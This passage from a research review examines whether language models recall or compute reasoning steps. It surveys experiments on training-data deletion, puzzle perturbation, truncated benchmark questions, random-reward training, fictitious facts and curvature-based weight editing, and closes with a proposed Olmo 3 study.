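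Deleting training text means retraining the model without it, which *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* calls computationally expensive and less practical. Comparing a single pair of models is also noisy, because two training runs differ for many reasons besides the missing text.

### What a model can still complete after deletion

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, retrained models in this way for thousands of passages at once. (This Liu is not the developer of infini-gram.) The experiment had four steps:

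1. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. The largest had 2.8 billion parameters.
2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them, and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 passages.
3. They deleted these passages from the training data. The weakest filter removed only exact copies of all 50 tokens. The strongest removed any 50-token window that shared even five tokens in a row with one of the passages.
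4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and ran the same test again.

After exact deletion, the new model still completed about 40 percent of the passages, or roughly 60,000 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. After the strongest filter, it completed about 1 percent. The shares were similar for all model sizes.

The researchers searched the original training data for text similar to a random sample of the survivors, and found near-duplicates for every one. One survivor is the famous sentence from the Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" added after "all men". Deleting this version has little effect because the web has many copies of the original and other variations.

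Other survivors are patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as the months of 2016 in order, counting in Roman numerals, or a price list with $2 off for 6 to 10 items, $3 off for 11 to 25, and so on. Patterns like these made up more of the survivors as the filter got stronger. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave the surviving passages to the original GPT-2 XL and to a model trained on separate data. Both models completed a larger share of the passages when the filter was stricter, as we would expect if the passages are predictable. Liu and colleagues found no survivors that looked like creative generalization.

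In a converse experiment, the team trained models on a text without showing them a recognizable piece of it. They made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each of several passages that were too recent for the models to have seen, such as part of a blog post about a quantum computing chip. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then complete the original passage verbatim. An exact search of the fine-tuning data for any long stretch of the passage would find nothing, although the model learned the passage from that data.

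These experiments used ordinary web text. Deciding what to delete is harder for reasoning steps. If a researcher deletes only the bakery solution, the model may still recall the line from a reworded copy, one of the semantic duplicates discussed earlier. If the researcher deletes every document that shares five tokens with "56 − 19 = 37", many subtraction worksheets go too, and the model may get worse at subtraction. A drop in accuracy would then show that the model learned subtraction from worksheets, which is not in question. A more useful experiment would delete every statement of this one result, in any notation, and keep all other subtraction text.

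Pretraining a current model for such an experiment would also take far more compute. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model takes about 770 times as much as pretraining Liu and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model. Repeating only a late stage of training would take less compute. Ettinger and colleagues did this when they compared mid-training with and without the leaked GSM8K problems, but they measured the benchmark score and not the reasoning steps.

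### Recited passages are only partly recalled

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, reduced the computation further by adding text instead of removing it. They continued training two copies of a Pythia checkpoint on almost the same data, but only one copy's data included new passages, repeated at regular intervals. The passages came from web pages published after the Pile's cutoff, so the checkpoint had not been trained on them.

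The second copy correctly predicted about 25 percent of 2,000 tokens from passages that the first copy could recite, even though the second copy had never seen those passages. These tokens therefore didn't need to be recalled.

Huang and colleagues also tested how the recited tokens depend on the trigger, the opening words that set off the recitation. While the model was processing the trigger, they replaced its internal state at one position with the state from a random text. If the next token changed, it depended on that part of the trigger. Only some tokens depended on the trigger, and their share fell as the recitation went on. Others depended on nearby grammar, such as a closing parenthesis that depends on the opening one. They conclude that the model may store information about some of the tokens and fill in the rest as it would in any other text.

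If the same is true of worked solutions, it may be wrong to call a whole step recalled, even when the solution appeared many times in the training text. The model could recall the choice to multiply by 3, for example, and fill in the words around it from general knowledge of English.

The same study gives a reason to be careful with low corpus counts. Some passages that a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model recited seemed to be rare in the training data. Huang and colleagues sorted these by hand:

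| Type | Share |
|---|---|
| Templates whose changing parts are usually in the prompt | 54% |
| Variants with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| Number sequences and repetitions | 17% |
| Combinations of common patterns | 8% |

For these passages, either string matching had missed other versions of the text, or a checkpoint from before the model trained on the text could already produce it. Worked solutions resemble templates and number sequences, so both problems probably affect them too.

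### Changing a logic puzzle

Changing the problem takes much less compute than retraining, and it works on models with private training data. But the changed problem can also be harder than the original, as with STIM's long-tail versions. Logic puzzles make it easier to keep the difficulty the same.

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "We are both knights." Ben can't be a knight, because then Ann would be a knight who had made a false statement. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Ben instead says, "At least one of us is a knight," Ann can't be a knight, because then Ben would be a knave telling the truth. So Ann is a knave and Ben is a knight. A model that repeated its memorized answer to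 the first puzzle would get both people wrong in the second.

The researchers measure memorization with a score called LiMem:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and solves 54 of those 90 after the change, its consistency is 0.6 and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36.

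The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, so they knew exactly which puzzles the models had seen. On training puzzles with eight people, scores reached about 0.5. Ordinary mistakes can't easily explain a score that high, because if a model solves every puzzle with probability p and its errors on the two versions are independent, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A model that scores 0.2 may therefore have memorized nothing.

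In one of the changes, the researchers redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, and accuracy fell almost to zero. They suggest that the models associate knights with honesty. A model can learn that association without recalling any particular solution, so it can fail on the changed puzzles without having memorized a puzzle.

The models also got better at new puzzles while they memorized the old ones. After fine-tuning on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no written steps, GPT-4o mini solved 52 percent of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Training on puzzles of one size usually helped with other sizes too. So a model may still be able to solve a puzzle by reasoning even if the puzzle is in its training data and the model has memorized it.

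Xie and colleagues graded only the final answers, but another of their results suggests that answers reveal little about the steps. GPT-4o mini improved on new puzzles even when every worked solution in its fine-tuning data had its steps in random order or contained a step from a different puzzle.

### Giving the model only part of the question

A model can't compute the answer to a question if the necessary information is missing. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, therefore cut off benchmark questions partway through and let models continue. They mainly tested Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from Alibaba. This table shows how often a model wrote the rest of the question exactly, given the first 60 percent:

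| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model reproduced the exact wording of half the questions in MATH-500 but none in the two newer benchmarks. Guessing can't explain this difference, so it is strong evidence, obtained without a corpus search, that many of the older questions had leaked into the model's training data.

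The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the shortened MATH-500 questions, while the Llama model answered 2.4 percent. Wu and colleagues treat this as evidence of memorization too, but it provides little evidence about whether the model recalled or computed the steps. In their main example, the prompt ends after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B model completed the question, which asks how many values of n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and then wrote a solution with the correct answer, 7.

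Once the model has written out the question, it has enough information to compute the answer. The number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power whenever n divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. The model recalled the question, but it may have either recalled or computed the solution. Asking about 2³⁶ would help show which it did, because the answer changes from 7 to 8.

### Gains from random rewards

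Wu and colleagues also investigated why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning rewarded its answers at random, instead of rewarding correct ones as usual. They generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't be in the training data. On these problems, correct rewards led to steady improvement, while random rewards brought no reliable improvement. They conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by bringing out memorized answers.

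If this were generally true, a gain from random rewards would be a simple test for recall. Ettinger and colleagues used random-reward training to check the Olmo 3 base model for contamination. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that such gains don't require leaked problems, and newer experiments on OLMo 2 support that claim.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues trained checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with random rewards and tested them on newly generated math problems. For a checkpoint from early in mid-training, accuracy rose from 13.5 percent to an average of about 27 percent over 16 runs, and to 57 percent in the best run. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining, trained on the same responses with the same rewards, gained only 2.9 points on average. The researchers think random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has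 but doesn't use reliably. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found no such gains for OLMo 2, but it used incorrect rewards instead of random ones and tested on existing benchmarks.

A gain from random rewards is therefore weak evidence of leakage, and the lack of one is weak evidence against it because the effect of random rewards depends so much on the checkpoint. A test of the base model also can't detect text that developers add later, such as the ZebraLogic copies that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

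Olmo 3 Instruct scored 18 percent on ZebraLogic after training on worked examples, 28.4 percent after training on pairs of answers, and 32.9 percent after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the last increase probably came from the copies in the reinforcement learning data. But the previous stage brought a larger increase, and they found no exact or semantic duplicates in its data. Measuring how much of the last 4.5 points came from the copies would require a second reinforcement learning run without them.

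### Real facts and invented ones

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, changed the facts in texts but kept their structure. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. Then they made ten versions of each text with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept the new versions consistent. For example, if the original says that 9 injured and 5 dead make 14 casualties, the new numbers must also add up.

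The models had the whole text in front of them, so they didn't need to remember anything. Even so, all nine models did worse on reasoning questions about the fictitious texts when the correct answer depended on the replaced details. The table shows the change for the two Olmo 3 models, in percentage points:

| Type of question | Olmo 3 7B Think | Olmo 3 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | −1.4 | −4.0 |
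| Dates and durations | −15.6 | −3.7 |
| Other inference | −7.4 | −15.7 |
| All reasoning questions | −8.1 | −7.8 |
| Finding a stated fact | −9.3 | −6.0 |

Both overall drops in reasoning are statistically significant, but neither drop in arithmetic is. Familiar content clearly helps these models, but whether it helps reasoning in particular is doubtful, because Olmo 3 Think lost as much accuracy when it only had to find a fact in the text as when it had to reason about it (last row). Unfamiliar names may simply be harder to read and copy.

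Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether the models were recalling the real answer instead of using the text. If so, a wrong answer about a fictitious space program would often be the right answer for Apollo. Only 1.0 percent of Olmo 3 Think's 994 wrong answers to reasoning questions and 2.5 percent of Olmo 3 Instruct's 1,634 matched the real answer.

This is good evidence that the models rarely recall an answer that contradicts the text. It is weaker evidence of how they answer questions about the original texts, where recall and computation give the same answer. A model could recall the length of the Apollo program when the text agrees with its memory and calculate it when the text disagrees.

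The study also can't show where in a chain of thought familiar facts help, because it scores answers rather than steps. Researchers could investigate this for Olmo 3 with the existing questions by finding the first step that goes wrong in the fictitious version and searching the training data for the factual version of that step.

### Removing memorization from the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to remove memorized text from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model without retraining it. They worked at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally.

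Their method depends on how the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, responds to small changes in the weights. Some changes make the model worse at predicting almost every text, so the average loss curves steeply upward. Other changes affect only a few texts, such as one memorized software license, so the average loss curve is nearly flat. The researchers therefore expected to find memorized passages in the directions of weight change where the curve is flat.

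The edit works on one weight matrix at a time. It first writes the matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ

Each part reads one pattern vⱼ from the layer's input and writes one pattern uᵢ to its output, and Cᵢⱼ is the strength of this connection. The curvature of a part is approximately λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ measures how strongly vⱼ occurs in the inputs and λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to uᵢ in the output. The researchers estimated both from about 20 million tokens. They ranked the parts by curvature, kept the top ones until these made up 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero. With four parts of curvature 50, 30, 15 and 5, they would keep the first two.

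They edited two matrices in each of three layers. Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9 percent of a set of passages from its training data, and afterwards only 3.4 percent. This table shows how much of its original performance the edited model kept on different kinds of task:

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
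| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Math, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit hurt arithmetic even more than factual recall and barely affected logic. In one GSM8K problem, it changed only the final sum. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before and after the edit, the model wrote the same chain of thought, with 4 × 20 = 80 and 2 × 80 = 160. The original model then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 260, while the edited model got 220. Merullo and colleagues note that not all of the edited model's solutions stayed this close to the original.

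### Is arithmetic stored knowledge?

These results fit the idea that a model recalls small sums much as it recalls a capital city. The plan for the sheep problem was still correct, and only a calculation went wrong. One of the math tests consists of adding and subtracting two-digit numbers, and a model could plausibly store most of those answers.

But Merullo and colleagues leave open a second explanation, that the model computes sums using parts of the network that do little else. The edit would remove these parts too, because changing them affects few texts. This explains the sheep example at least as well, since the edited model still got 4 × 20 right but failed on 20 + 80 + 160, which the model is less likely to have memorized.

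Arithmetic may also be more sensitive than logic to any kind of damage, because a single wrong digit makes a sum wrong, while a logical argument can still come out right when the model is slightly less precise. The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. A useful comparison would be an edit that removes random parts of the model and does the same amount of general harm.

Testing the edited model on longer numbers could help separate these explanations. Dalton's search of the Olmo 3 post-training data found matches for most two-digit sums but none for six-digit sums. If the edit mainly removes stored results, it should harm two-digit sums more than the single-digit steps of a long addition that the model writes out. If it removes a mechanism for calculating, or just makes the model less precise, it should harm long sums at least as much as two-digit ones.

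Curvature may not cleanly separate memorization from everything else. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea on small image classifiers that had memorized 500 images of random noise. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 directions with the highest curvature gave nearly full accuracy on real images and less than 30 percent on the noise. In the last layer, no choice of directions separated the two. In a related test with wrongly labeled images, the separation was much clearer when they measured curvature on correctly labeled images only.

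The researchers edited three layers of OLMo 2, which they chose because editing them worked well. The results show that these layers contain parts that matter for both recitation and arithmetic, but not that the two use the same mechanism. Some memorized text probably remains elsewhere in the model.

### Where these tests agree with a corpus search

Corpus searches and interventions usually agree about long passages. When Liu and colleagues deleted exact copies, their model could no longer complete about 60 percent of the passages, so the copies were the source for those. The model could still complete many of the others because of near-duplicates, which a search that allows small differences could find.

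The results for facts also fit corpus counts. After Merullo and colleagues' edit, OLMo 2 kept nearly all its accuracy on common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, but lost 78 percent of its accuracy on the rarest kind, the names of companies' chief executives. The researchers ordered the facts only roughly by frequency, using results from an older OLMo model with different training data.

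For other text, either method can indicate recall when the other does not. A search finds a match for every token of a passage that Pythia recites, but a model that never saw the passage can predict a quarter of those tokens. When Liu and colleagues scramble half the tokens of a passage, a search for a long stretch finds no match, but the model still learns the passage. Matches without recall should be much more common for short equations than in either experiment.

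No known study runs both a corpus search and an intervention on the same reasoning steps, though some come close. Liu and colleagues did both, but for web text. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for duplicates of benchmark problems and trained models on duplicates, but scored final answers rather than individual steps. Ruis and colleagues searched for the answers to individual steps, but estimated each document's influence instead of removing documents.

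Such a study is possible with Olmo 3. Researchers could collect a few thousand correct steps, search the data from every training stage for each one, and then change a number in each problem. They should count a step as recalled only if the model repeats the old result, such as 111 dollars when the answer is now 99, because any other wrong number could be an ordinary mistake. They could instead change an earlier line of the chain, for example by writing 38 rolls instead of 37. This is harder to interpret, because the model could also reach 111 by correcting the error and computing the result.

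The results would supply the two match rates needed for the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 steps repeat the old result and 120 of them have a match, while 1,800 steps change correctly and 540 of them have a match. The match rates are 60 and 30 percent, so a match doubles the odds of recall from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9. About four in five steps with a match would still be computed. For the steps that have a match and repeat the old result, the researchers could then continue training from an earlier checkpoint, with and without the matching documents, as Huang and colleagues did with Pythia.
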